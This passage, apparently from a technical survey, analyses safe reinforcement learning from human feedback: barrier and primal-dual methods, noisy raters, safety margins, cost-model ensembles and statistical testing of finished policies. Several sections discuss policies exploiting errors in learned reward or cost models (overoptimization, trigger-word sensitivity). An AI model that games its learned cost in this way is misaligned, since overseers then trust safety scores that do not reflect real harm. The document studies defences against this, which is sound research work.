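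Labels on individual steps may transfer better because they can record whether a violation happened, rather than whether the expert could still have avoided one. Chirra and colleagues report reusing a learned cost, without new feedback, to train from scratch an agent with a different body.

Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from several systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. The result comes close to the failure set if at least one of the systems is very agile, but it leaves out any hazard that even one constraint misses. Work on rewards supports the idea. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can remove ambiguity about the reward. It also provides algorithms for choosing which of the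 available environments to use for the expert's next demonstration.

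## Keeping every training policy safe using only human answers

A trained cost model fails partly because policy updates move the policy away from the data the model was trained on. Two methods from 2026 avoid this by not using a cost model. At each update, people judge trajectories just produced by the current policy, so coverage is no longer a problem. But the theorems assume a known link function, meaning the algorithm must know exactly how the probability of each answer depends on the true cost.

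### Turning answers back into costs

Call the limit minus a trajectory's total cost its margin, which is positive when the trajectory is within the limit. A policy's margin, d − J_c(π), is the average margin of its trajectories. Suppose raters answer "safe" with probability σ(margin), where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. If 200 of 256 raters call a trajectory safe, the share p is 78%, and inverting the curve gives a margin of

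ln( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ 1.27.

Averaging over many trajectories estimates the policy's margin. Comparisons work the same way but give the difference in cost between two trajectories. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) introduced this kind of inversion for problems without constraints.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses human feedback inside a primal-dual loop. Raters answer the same kinds of question as in Safe RLHF. Their comparisons are used to update the policy, and their safety labels are used to adjust the multiplier. One version of the algorithm compares actions in every state, which requires the ability to restart the environment from any state. The other shifts the policy's parameters in a random direction and checks whether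 the new policy does better.

After T updates, with M raters per question and trajectories of H steps, the expected violation of the first version is at most of order

1/√T + L √(log M / M) + γ^H / (1 − γ),

where L is the steepest slope of the inverted curve. This bounds the violation of the average cost over all T policies, so cautious policies can cancel unsafe ones. The second version has a similar guarantee with slower rates.

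The constant L can be very large because the inverted curve is steep where raters nearly all agree. With γ = 0.9 and step costs between 0 and 1, the total cost cannot exceed 10, but L is about 22,000. With 256 raters per question, the middle term is then above 3,000, ignoring constant factors. The theorem therefore shows that the method converges but gives little information about the violation in a run of realistic size. In the paper's simulations, 64 raters per question did almost as well as 256.

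### A barrier instead of a multiplier

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask for more. They want every policy that training runs to be feasible, including the nudged policies that serve only to show which way to move. Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, maximises

J_r(π) + η Σ_i log α_i(π),

where α_i is the policy's margin on constraint i and η is a small weight. The logarithm falls without bound as a margin approaches zero, which keeps the policy away from the limit. In the earlier choice between a shortcut and a detour, with a limit of 0.3 and η = 0.05, the best policy takes the shortcut 25% of the time instead of 30%.

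In the gradient of this formula, each constraint has weight η/α_i. With η = 0.05, the weight is 0.1 at a margin α_i of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.005. The weight acts like a multiplier that rises before the policy reaches the limit, whereas a primal-dual multiplier rises only after the policy crosses it.

In *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) developed such updates for constraints that the learner can measure only with noise. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) then proved that these updates keep every policy feasible, with high probability, when the agent observes its rewards and costs. Chen and colleagues replace those observations with human answers.

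### One update of ZO-LBPG

The algorithm starts from a policy known to be feasible and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy many times. Ask several raters whether each trajectory meets each limit, invert the shares and average the results. This estimates each margin.
2. Subtract a confidence width from each estimate. With high probability, the result is no larger than the true margin, so the barrier pushes at least as hard as it should.
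3. Nudge the parameters in a fresh random direction for each of many trajectories, and rerun the trajectory with the same random numbers. Ask raters which of the two is more helpful and which is more harmless. The inverted answers, multiplied by their directions, average out to the gradients of reward and of each margin.
4. Combine the gradients, using the weights η/α_i with the reduced margins from step 2.
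5. Move the parameters in that direction, but not far enough to use up more than half of any margin.

Reusing the random numbers in step 3 makes both policies take the same actions until their choices first differ, which removes most of the random variation from the comparison. For a language model, this means sampling both responses with the same seed. Liu, Kline and Wei's method uses one direction for a whole update, so its gradient estimate can be far off in any single update, even though it is right on average over many. The fresh directions matter because safety requires each step to be right.

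If every rater says "safe", the inverted curve gives an infinite margin. Liu, Kline and Wei prevent this by cutting off the share of "safe" answers when it is too extreme. Chen and colleagues instead extend the curve with a straight line, so the bias from having only M raters shrinks like 1/M. The bound for the cut-off shrinks like 1/√M.

The limit in step 5 follows from a short calculation. Let α be the reduced margin, β an upper estimate of how fast the margin changes as the parameters move, and B a bound on how quickly that rate can itself change. Moving a distance u lowers the margin by at most βu + Bu²/2. The algorithm keeps u at or below

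α / (√(Bα) + 2β),

and substituting this value shows that the loss is at most α/2. With α = 0.2, β = 0.3 and B = 0.5, the longest step is 0.22, and the margin loses at most 0.08.

### The safety theorem

Repeated halving could shrink a margin almost to zero, so the proof also uses the barrier's push. With one constraint, once the margin falls below a threshold proportional to η, the push outweighs everything else and the margin cannot shrink further. A single step can at most halve a margin above the threshold, so the margin never drops below half the threshold.

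The theorem covers m constraints. If each update's estimates are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every updated policy has margins of at least kη and every nudged policy has margins of at least kη/2. Here

k = (3/2) × (ℓ / (18 m L_V))^m,

where L_V bounds how fast a margin can change as the parameters move, and ℓ is explained below. This guarantee concerns each policy's expected cost, so it is weaker than SABRE's, which rules out every unsafe step.

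The proof relies on the known link function, the feasible starting policy, and action probabilities that vary smoothly with the parameters. It also requires that, near the limit, some direction always increases every nearly exhausted margin at a rate of at least ℓ, which is a stronger condition than positive slack.

The guaranteed floor is very low when there are several constraints, because progress on one can offset losses on another. Even in the best case, where ℓ equals L_V, k is 1/12 for one constraint and about 1/105,000 for three. The proof's sample sizes are also impractically large. For a small problem with γ = 0.85, one constraint, η = 0.05 and the best possible ℓ, its formulas require more than 10²² trajectories per update.

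### Why margins need more accuracy than gradients

An error in a margin does more damage than an equal error in the constraint's gradient because the gradient's weight, η/α, is inversely proportional to the margin α. Suppose η and the true margin are both 0.05, so the weight is 1. An error of 0.01 in the gradient then adds 0.01 to the error of the update. But if the margin is estimated as 0.04, the weight rises to 1.25, which makes the barrier term 25% too large. In general, the gradients must be accurate to order η and the margins to order η².

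To finish within roughly ε of the best reward, engineers must choose η in proportion to ε. Estimating the margins to order ε² takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ trajectories per update, and there are about ε⁻² updates. That makes ε⁻⁶ trajectories, the same rate that Ni and Kamgarpour need with observed costs. Human feedback adds another factor of ε⁻² for the raters who judge each trajectory. With P parameters in the policy, the total number of answers is of order

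ε⁻⁸ + P⁵ε⁻⁷,

ignoring logarithms. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 256. Chen and colleagues stress that this leading term does not depend on P, but it leads only when ε is below 1/P⁵. With eight parameters, that is about 0.00003, so for practical purposes the cost depends heavily on the size of the policy.

### The experiments

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with an adapted version of Liu, Kline and Wei's second algorithm. The synthetic task had six states, three actions and three constraints, and they ran it with ten random seeds at two noise levels. In the language-model task, they used three seeds and trained eight parameters attached to a frozen three-billion-parameter model.

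| Task | Method | Infeasible policies | Worst margin | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, low noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.081 | 0.58 below the best |
| Synthetic, low noise | Primal-dual | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0.08 below the best |
| Synthetic, high noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.127 | 0.93 below the best |
| Synthetic, high noise | Primal-dual | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0.18 below the best |
| Language model | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | Helpfulness 2.74 |
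| Language model | Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.51 | Helpfulness 2.94 |

The table counts only updated policies, but in the synthetic task the nudged policies also stayed feasible under ZO-LBPG, with a worst margin of +0.048. The primal-dual method's average margin was close to zero over the second half of training, as its theorem guarantees.

Staying safe meant giving up a good deal of reward in the synthetic task. The starting policy was 1.44 below the best, and ZO-LBPG closed about 60% of that gap with low noise and 35% with high noise. The sacrifice was smaller for the language model, where helpfulness started at 2.39. The primal-dual method's feasible policies alone averaged 2.86, so some of its lead came from policies that broke the limit.

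The language-model margins are estimates with a standard error of about 0.05, so the lowest one, +0.025, is not clearly positive. But noise would produce a lowest estimate of about that size among 900 policies whose true margins are near 0.17, where ZO-LBPG settled. Each nudged policy produced only one response, so the experimenters could check those policies only on average.

These results support a tuned version of the algorithm more than they support the theorem. Chen and colleagues computed the confidence widths from the observed spread of the estimates instead of from the proof's formulas. For the synthetic task, they set the bound B to 0.5, five times the largest value they had measured, while the theorem's formula gives about 110.

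Both papers also used simulated raters. In the language-model task, a trained reward model and a trained cost model scored each response, and the raters' answers were sampled from Bradley–Terry probabilities based on those scores. Each run used about 157 million answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) reports that people took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. At that pace, one person would need at least 65 working years to provide the answers for a single run.

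### Raters who sometimes answer at random

Since the simulated raters followed the same Bradley–Terry model that the algorithms inverted, the experiments could not show what happens when people's answers don't fit that model. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes simulated raters who make mistakes or mainly remember the end of a clip, because tests with ideal raters alone are unrealistic.

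Even Christiano and colleagues did not use the plain Bradley–Terry curve. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since raters make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. Under this assumption, the probability of a "safe" answer is

0.9 σ(margin) + 0.05.

Suppose 90% of a policy's trajectories have a margin of +0.5 and the other 10% have a margin of −5. Inverting the plain curve then gives the following, with unlimited answers:

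| Trajectories | True margin | Share of "safe" answers | Margin after inversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | +0.5 | 61.0% | +0.45 |
| 10% | −5 | 5.6% | −2.82 |
| Average | −0.05 | | +0.12 |

The policy is infeasible but appears feasible. Extra answers only bring the estimated margin closer to +0.12. With 1,024 trajectories, 256 raters and the multiplier from the language-model experiment, the confidence width would be about 0.09. Subtracting it would leave a margin of about +0.03, so the policy would still appear feasible.

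At least 5% of raters call even a disastrous trajectory safe, so no margin inverted from their answers can fall below −2.94. This policy would still appear to have a margin of +0.11 even if its bad trajectories had margins of −100. Random answers can also make a policy look worse than it is, when its rare trajectories are unusually good. But with the heavy-tailed costs that Li, Ruan and Geng describe, the error makes unsafe policies look safe.

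If engineers know the rate r of random answers, they can correct each share before inverting it:

(p − r/2) / (1 − r).

With r = 0.1, the shares of 61.0% and 5.6% become 62.2% and 0.7%, which correspond to the true margins. The corrected curve is still smooth and strictly increasing, so it meets the theorem's assumption about the link function, and the safety guarantee applies again. Random answers still increase the number of raters needed. For a trajectory with a margin of −5, the same precision takes about ten times as many raters.

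The correction is sensitive to the assumed rate. If engineers assume 9% when the true rate is 10%, the example policy's estimated margin is +0.005, and the policy passes again.

### When nobody knows the rate

An algorithm cannot learn the rate of random answering from the safety answers alone. If raters who never answer at random judged a policy with margins of +0.45 and −2.82, they would give the same pattern of answers as the raters in the example. One policy is feasible and the other is not, so no algorithm that sees only these answers can classify both correctly.

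Engineers therefore need outside information to estimate how often raters answer at random. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes fitting this rate along with the rest of the preference model, but this works only if the assumed shape of the curve is right. Researchers who test human senses face the same problem with lapses of attention. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes "catch trials", which are questions with obvious answers mixed in with the ordinary ones. A rater who answers at random 10% of the time gets 5% of these wrong. Estimating the rate of random answers with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,900 catch trials, and the rate must be the same on ordinary questions.

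Even when the rate is unknown, the majority verdict on each trajectory is still reliable. Random answers move the share of "safe" answers towards 50% but never across it, so with enough raters the majority correctly marks 10% of the example policy's trajectories as over the limit. These verdicts are enough to enforce a cap on how often trajectories go over the limit, but not a cap on average cost.

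Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, use majority verdicts to train a policy when the link function is unknown. Their algorithm changes the policy slightly at random, asks raters whether the old or the changed policy did better, and moves towards the one that most raters prefer. The link function only has to be symmetric, smooth and increasing, and the curve with random answers meets these conditions. They prove that the algorithm approaches a policy that no small change improves noticeably, up to an error that depends on how well raters can distinguish two policies.

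That error can be large if raters compare single trajectories. Even if raters never answered randomly, they would prefer the example policy 56% of the time to one whose trajectories all have a margin of zero, although the example policy's average margin is lower. Zhang and Ying therefore have raters compare batches of trajectories by their average. The smallest difference that raters can reliably detect shrinks like 1/√D for batches of D trajectories, but they acknowledge that people may not average large batches accurately. Their method also has no constraints, and adding a log barrier would require the size of each margin, which a majority verdict doesn't give.

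## Tightening the limit to absorb cost-model error

Engineers who cannot remove the errors in a learned cost can still leave room for them. The simplest way is to train against a limit of d − β instead of d, where β is the safety margin. Suppose that for every policy training might return, the learned cost underestimates the total by at most β:

J_c(π) − J_ĉ(π) ≤ β.

If training returns a policy with J_ĉ(π) ≤ d − β, then

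J_c(π) ≤ J_ĉ(π) + β ≤ d,

so the true limit holds. The proof works for any algorithm and any environment, and overestimates do not affect it. But β has to cover the policy that training actually picks. Training favours policies whose cost ĉ underestimates, so a typical error across policies is too small a margin.

### The price in reward

Let ξ be the slack, so the safest policy has a total cost of d − ξ. Take the best policy within the limit d and mix its visit distribution with the safest policy's, giving the safest a share of β/ξ. The mixture's cost is at most

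(1 − β/ξ) d + (β/ξ)(d − ξ) = d − β,

so it meets the lowered limit. Its reward falls short of the best policy's by β/ξ of the gap between the two. With ξ = 0.05 and β = 0.02, the margin therefore costs at most 40% of that gap. With β above ξ, no policy qualifies.

The loss equals the bound in the earlier choice between a shortcut and a detour. The limit and the slack are both 0.3 there, and a margin of 0.1 cuts the share of shortcuts from 30% to 20%, which loses a third of the reward. In other problems the loss can be smaller than the bound, but it is at least λ*β, because the reward curve is concave and the multiplier λ* is its slope at d. Suppose the hospital robot's best policy makes ten more deliveries than its safest, the slack is 1.5 bumps, and λ* is four deliveries per bump. With a margin of half a bump, the robot makes between 2 and 3.3 fewer deliveries.

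### Slack by the learned cost and by the true cost

The training constraint uses the learned cost ĉ, so ξ in this calculation is the slack under ĉ, and the 40% is relative to the best policy that is feasible under ĉ. Engineers would rather compare with the best policy that is feasible under the true cost.

That comparison is less favourable. If ĉ can also overestimate totals by up to β, the best truly feasible policy may have an estimated cost of d + β, and the policy with the lowest true cost may have an estimated cost of d − ξ + β, where ξ is now the true slack. The mixture then needs a share of 2β/ξ from the safest policy. With the same numbers, it gives up as much as 80% of the reward gap between the two policies. The argument holds only if the true slack is at least 2β.

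Engineers can measure the learned slack by training a policy to minimise ĉ. If the learned slack is at least β, that policy also satisfies the limit under the true cost.

### Tighter limits in experiments

Li, Ruan and Geng tested tighter limits in their Goal task, where the standard preference-trained cost model had led to a true cost of 27 against a limit of 20. They retrained with targets of 18, 15 and 10. The true cost fell, but the trade-off between reward and cost was worse than with their dead zone. They also object that preference labels contain the limit only implicitly, so engineers have no number to lower. Engineers could still require a learned total of at most −β instead of 0, but β would be in log-odds, and they would not know how many log-odds correspond to seven excess collisions.

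Another way to tighten the limit is to raise the multiplier, λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a method that leaves the language model unchanged, samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward minus λ times learned cost. For one three-billion-parameter model, calibration gave λ = 0.6. When separate reward and cost models scored the results, raising λ to 2 reduced helpfulness and made the responses only marginally less harmful. Ratings from GPT-4o-mini barely changed even between λ = 0 and λ = 2. The paper attributes this to a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but part of the improvement may also exist only in the scores of learned cost models.

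A margin also does nothing if training fails to meet the lowered limit. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a model that learns from recorded episodes and takes its remaining cost budget as an input. They set the budget to between 70% and 100% of the real limit. The table gives the resulting true cost as a multiple of the real limit.

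| Task | Target 70% | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hard road, dense traffic | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Medium road, average traffic | 1.85 | 1.97 | 1.86 | 1.92 |

In the last task, the cost stayed at nearly twice the limit regardless of the target. The simulator supplied exact costs, so this happened because the policy didn't follow its budget, not because of an error in a cost model.

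### Margins from statistics

Under realizability, β can be estimated from the labels by keeping every cost function in the class that fits them well enough, so that the true cost is among those kept with high probability. The margin for a policy is then the largest total cost that any of these functions gives it, minus its total cost under ĉ. OptPess-LP raises costs in this way. A margin that varies by policy is less conservative than a uniform one, because a policy that stays in well-understood situations needs only a small margin.

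*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) gives a formula for uncertain rewards when only their mean and covariance are known. Applied to costs, it requires

average learned cost + κ × (standard deviation of the policy's average error) ≤ limit per step,

where κ = √((1 − ε)/ε) and ε is the permitted probability of failure. For ε = 0.02, κ is 7. Suppose the error in each situation has a standard deviation of 0.002. If the robot divides its 200 steps equally among 100 situations with independent errors, the margin is 7 × 0.0002 × 200 = 0.28 bumps. If it spends the whole shift in one situation, or if all the errors move together, the margin is 2.8 bumps, which is more than its slack of 1.5.

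The problem stays convex, so standard solvers can solve it. But this version of the formula assumes the learned cost is correct on average, which isn't true of a classifier with a blind spot. If the true cost is outside the function class, as with the necklace on the corridor floor, every function in the plausible set may also be wrong.

Some margins in language-model training cover even less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the average learned cost with an upper confidence bound on it, to allow for an unlucky sample of prompts. If learned costs have a standard deviation of 3, the 95% margin shrinks from about 0.16 with 1,000 responses to 0.016 with 100,000, while the error in ĉ stays the same. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of learned cost, so that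 the new policy is no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given level. This can catch rare bad responses that an average would hide, provided that ĉ is high for them.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

A popular substitute for a confidence set is to train several cost models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using ensembles of five and a much larger model as the true reward. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They flipped 25% of the training labels and used each rule to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Selecting by the mean eventually lowered the true reward, but selecting by either of the two more cautious rules did not. The ensembles'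 final true reward was up to about 75% higher than the average for single models.

When the policy was trained with reinforcement learning instead, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which reduced performance considerably.

For costs, the cautious rule is to use the highest estimate in the ensemble. This is safe if, in every situation, at least one model does not underestimate the cost. Coste and colleagues trained all five of their models on identical data, varying only the random seed. Five classifiers trained this way on the same footage of a dim corridor may all miss every bump there, in which case their spread, and therefore the margin, would be zero.

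Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation 0.02 and an individual part with standard deviation 0.01, both normally distributed. The models' predictions then have a standard deviation of about 0.01 around their mean. If engineers add twice that to the ensemble's mean, the true cost still exceeds the raised estimate about 16% of the time, with five models or with a hundred, because averaging does not reduce the shared error. The same margin would be very safe if the errors were independent, since they would largely cancel out.

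Ensemble members are likely to share errors in the regions a policy is likely to visit. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model's preferences with those of a stronger model, treated as ground truth. The two agreed on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses resembled the training data but on only 58.1% when they did not, where chance agreement is 50%. Dai, Chen and colleagues warn that all members of an ensemble may err in the same way on unfamiliar responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes another possible shared error, in which a cost model reacts to trigger words more than to meaning. Training with new random seeds would probably not remove it.

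More recent work changes how the uncertainty enters training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) includes it in the policy's objective and estimates it with ensembles or by prompting a language model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution instead of a single score, then takes a worst case over nearby distributions to get one effective reward. The equivalent calculation for a normally distributed cost gives an effective cost equal to the mean plus the variance divided by 2η, where η sets how much the worst case may deviate. This makes the choice of penalty less arbitrary, but the formula adds almost nothing if the model's prediction for the corridor is wrong and its variance is near zero.

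### A worst case over possible costs

Instead of relying on a statistical argument, robust constrained decision processes specify a set of possible models and require the policy to meet the limit under every one. When only the cost is uncertain, strong duality still holds. The worst-case total cost is convex in the policy's visit frequencies, so the earlier duality proof still works, though it now requires positive slack in the worst case.

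*Trading Safety Versus Performance* (Chow, Pavone and colleagues, 2015) uses such a set for a swarm of robots that must reach its targets before a deadline. Each travel time may exceed its estimate by up to a stated maximum, and the total excess may not exceed a budget Γ. The paper proves that the best policy can be found by solving a robust linear program over visit distributions. If Γ is large enough for every excess to reach its maximum, the problem becomes an ordinary one with raised costs.

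For the hospital robot, suppose ĉ may be too low by up to 0.01 for each state-action pair. The full worst case, in which every pair has the maximum error, adds 2 bumps per shift. With Γ = 0.1, at most ten pairs can have the maximum error, and in the worst case these are the ten that the policy visits most. If they account for half its steps, the margin is 1 bump per shift. For a classifier that can miss a bump completely, even a budget for one missed pair is restrictive, because no policy could then average more than two visits per shift to any pair that ĉ marks as safe.

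In language-model training, the uncertainty set often contains data distributions instead of costs. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains the reward model, and then the policy, for the worst distribution within a fixed distance of the training data. The policy step varies only the prompt distribution and keeps the learned reward fixed, so it prepares the policy for different prompts but not for errors in the reward model's scores.

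Strong duality can fail when the transitions are uncertain too. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proves this with a two-state example. The agent earns 1 for each step at home but must spend some time away, and its attempts to leave succeed with a probability between 25% and 75%. Reward is lowest if attempts usually succeed, but the constraint is hardest to meet if they usually fail. With γ = 0.5 and a required discounted total of 0.1 away from home, the paper's formulas give a best reward of 1.727 and a dual value of 1.755. The best reward is a convex function of the requirement rather than a concave one.

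The paper's alternative uses no multiplier. It improves the reward when the policy meets the constraints and otherwise reduces the violation. Its bounds on lost reward and on violation both include a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set, and longer training does not remove this term. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) avoids the term but needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ iterations instead of ε⁻².

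None of these proofs shows that the true cost is in the set. The engineers have to choose the set, and if they choose a narrow one, the margin appears to sacrifice little reward.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The coverage bounds offer another source of β, because they turn an error rate on the training data and a cap on the policy's movement into a bound on total error. Suppose the classifier misses violations on one step in 1,000 of its training distribution, and training keeps every visit ratio at or below 4. Over 200 steps, the margin is

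200 × 4 × 0.001 = 0.8 bumps.

With a learned slack of 1.5, the lost reward is up to 53% of the gap. A cap of 3 on χ² would instead require tightening the limit by 200 × √4 × √0.001 ≈ 12.6 bumps, so capping the largest ratio works much better for rare, complete misses. Mixing the visits of two policies within the cap keeps the largest ratio within it, so the formula for lost reward still holds. However, the best and safest policies must both be chosen from those within the cap, and the slack among them may be smaller.

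Dai, Chen and colleagues impose a different kind of cap by giving the lowest possible value to any token that the preference data would never contain at that point. They prove that training converges to the best policy that avoids such tokens. The cap removes the infinite visit ratios, but it does not determine β, because a policy can still concentrate on familiar responses that the model scores wrongly. About a quarter of the comparisons between familiar responses were wrong. Estimating the error rate requires fresh human labels.

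### From prediction error to a violation probability

Su and colleagues prove a theorem that looks like a complete answer. Their method, Boundary-to-Region, discards recorded episodes that exceed the limit and relabels the rest as if each had started with a budget of exactly d. A model then learns to imitate them. In the theorem, σ bounds the average error of the cost prediction at each step, H is the number of steps, and no step costs more than C. If β exceeds σH and the predicted total stays at or below d − β/2, the theorem states that

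P(total cost > d) ≤ exp( −(β − σH)² / (2HC²) ).

σ is an assumption. Su and colleagues base it on the premise that the model is expressive enough to predict costs accurately, but they acknowledge that unfamiliar states can violate the assumption.

The printed proof also does not establish its conclusion. It shows that the total error is probably below β, but adding β to the tightened limit of d − β/2 gives d + β/2, which is above the original limit d. The argument works if the predicted total is at most d − β and the bound σ holds at every step, regardless of what happened in earlier steps.

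Even then, the hospital robot needs a margin of about 37 bumps when its limit is two. With σ = 0.01 and C = 1, the average error accounts for σH = 2 bumps, and keeping the probability of a bad shift below 5% adds another √(2 × 200 × ln 20) ≈ 35.

The experiments are much more encouraging than the theorem. Boundary-to-Region kept the average cost within the limit in 35 of 38 simulated tasks, including the medium-road task in which tighter budgets had failed. But the method subtracts the true cost of each step from the remaining budget. If a classifier supplied those costs, it could miss every collision with a person in the dim corridor, and the robot would still have its full budget at the end.

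## Testing the finished policy against fresh human labels

Engineers choose a safety margin before they know which policy it will have to cover. Once training ends, they can run the finished policy, have people label its behavior and measure the cost model's error directly. This test can support a much stronger guarantee about the deployed policy, though it doesn't cover the policies that ran during training.

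### Train, then test

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) introduced a general framework for this, called Seldonian optimisation. The user defines unsafe behavior and sets δ, the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns something unsafe. Such algorithms usually take four steps:

1. Split the data into a training part and a test part.
2. Use the training part to choose a candidate policy.
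3. Use the test part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The test data must be separate from the data used to choose the candidate policy, because a policy that looked safe by chance during selection could otherwise pass the test for the same reason.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the design to language models in a method called HC-RLHF. The method trains the candidate much as Safe RLHF does, but uses a more pessimistic constraint so that the candidate is more likely to pass the test. It adds four times the confidence margin for a training batch, plus twice the margin for the test set, to the average learned cost.

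For the test, the candidate answers m new prompts and the cost model scores each answer. The upper bound is

average score + t × (standard deviation of the scores) / √m,

where t comes from Student's t distribution. In the experiments, m was 4,000 and δ was 0.1, so t was about 1.28. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3, the margin is 0.06, and a candidate passes a limit of 0 when its average score is at most −0.06.

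By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns either a policy within the limit or "no solution found". If it returns a policy whose expected score is above the limit, that policy passed the test, so the upper bound was at or below the limit and therefore below the expected score. A valid upper bound is below the expected score with probability at most δ. "No solution found" counts as safe, but the theorem doesn't cover an older model that engineers go back to after that result.

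The t-based bound also assumes that the average score is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for thousands of ordinary scores but not for scores that include rare disasters. The hospital robot that has no bumps on 49 shifts out of 50 and a hundred on the other averages two bumps per shift, so it should fail a limit of one. But a test of 40 shifts has a 45% chance of including no bad shift, in which case the measured average and standard deviation are both zero and the robot passes. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the normality assumption but requires a known range for the scores. For scores between −10 and 10, it would raise the margin in the language-model test from 0.06 to 0.34.

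To check the theorem, the experimenters ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 resampled training examples each time and a limit of 0. Every candidate passed its test and met the limit on a large held-out set. Thirty independent successes would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. However, resampled runs are not fully independent, and because no candidate was unsafe, the experiment could not check whether the test rejects unsafe candidates.

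On a three-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF met all five limits tested (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The comparison used only one run per limit, which the paper acknowledges is too few to establish a failure rate. HC-RLHF's advantage probably comes from its pessimistic training, because its test can only reject a candidate, not improve it.

### What the theorem certifies

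The theorem bounds the probability that the following quantity is positive:

g(π) = E[ĉ(x, y)] − d,

where x is a prompt and y is the policy's response. The true cost c appears neither here nor in the proof. If the cost model gave every response a score of −1, every policy would pass a limit of 0 and the theorem would still hold. So would the earlier policy that spends a quarter of its steps on missed violations.

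HC-RLHF also trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point. A cost limit of 0 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm.

The held-out checks used the same learned cost. The main outside evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini, which compared responses from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF to 100 new prompts. For the model used in the comparison of limits, GPT-4o-mini judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. This suggests that HC-RLHF's responses are less harmful, but it does not show whether either policy met a limit on true harm.

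### Fresh labels on the candidate's own outputs

Engineers can fix this by running the same test on new human labels instead of the scores. They freeze the candidate policy, randomly sample prompts that users send, collect one response to each, and ask people whether each response is a violation. For now, we assume the labels are correct.

If the true violation rate is θ, the chance of finding no violations in n independent responses is (1 − θ)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for θ gives the 95% upper bound:

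θ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no violations in 3,000 responses, the bound is about 0.1%. One violation would raise it to 0.16%, and ten to 0.57%. These are Clopper–Pearson bounds, which use exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. The harm detector in that paper may be a classifier or a human moderator. If it is a classifier, the bound again applies to harm as the classifier labels it.

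The bound doesn't require realizability, because the test doesn't fit a function to the labels. It also doesn't require coverage by old data, because the labels come from the candidate's own outputs. The bound remains valid even if the cost model is poor, though the candidate is then more likely to fail the test.

To pass the test, a policy's violation rate must be well below the limit. If the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.05%, a test of 3,000 responses has only a 22% chance of finding no violations. To give this policy a 90% chance of passing, engineers need about 25,500 labels and can allow up to 17 violations.

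A limit on average cost can be much harder to test than a limit on the rate of violations. The robot could have from 0 to 200 bumps in a shift. If that range is the only assumption, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 240,000 shifts to reduce the 95% margin to half a bump. Testing a limit on the share of bad shifts takes far fewer shifts.

### When the labellers make mistakes

Suppose people wrongly flag a share f of safe responses and miss a share m of violations. The share of responses they flag is then

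p = (1 − m)θ + f(1 − θ).

With f = 5%, m = 20% and a true rate of 1%, this is

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 5.75%.

Most of the flags are false alarms. Solving the first equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) / (1 − m − f).

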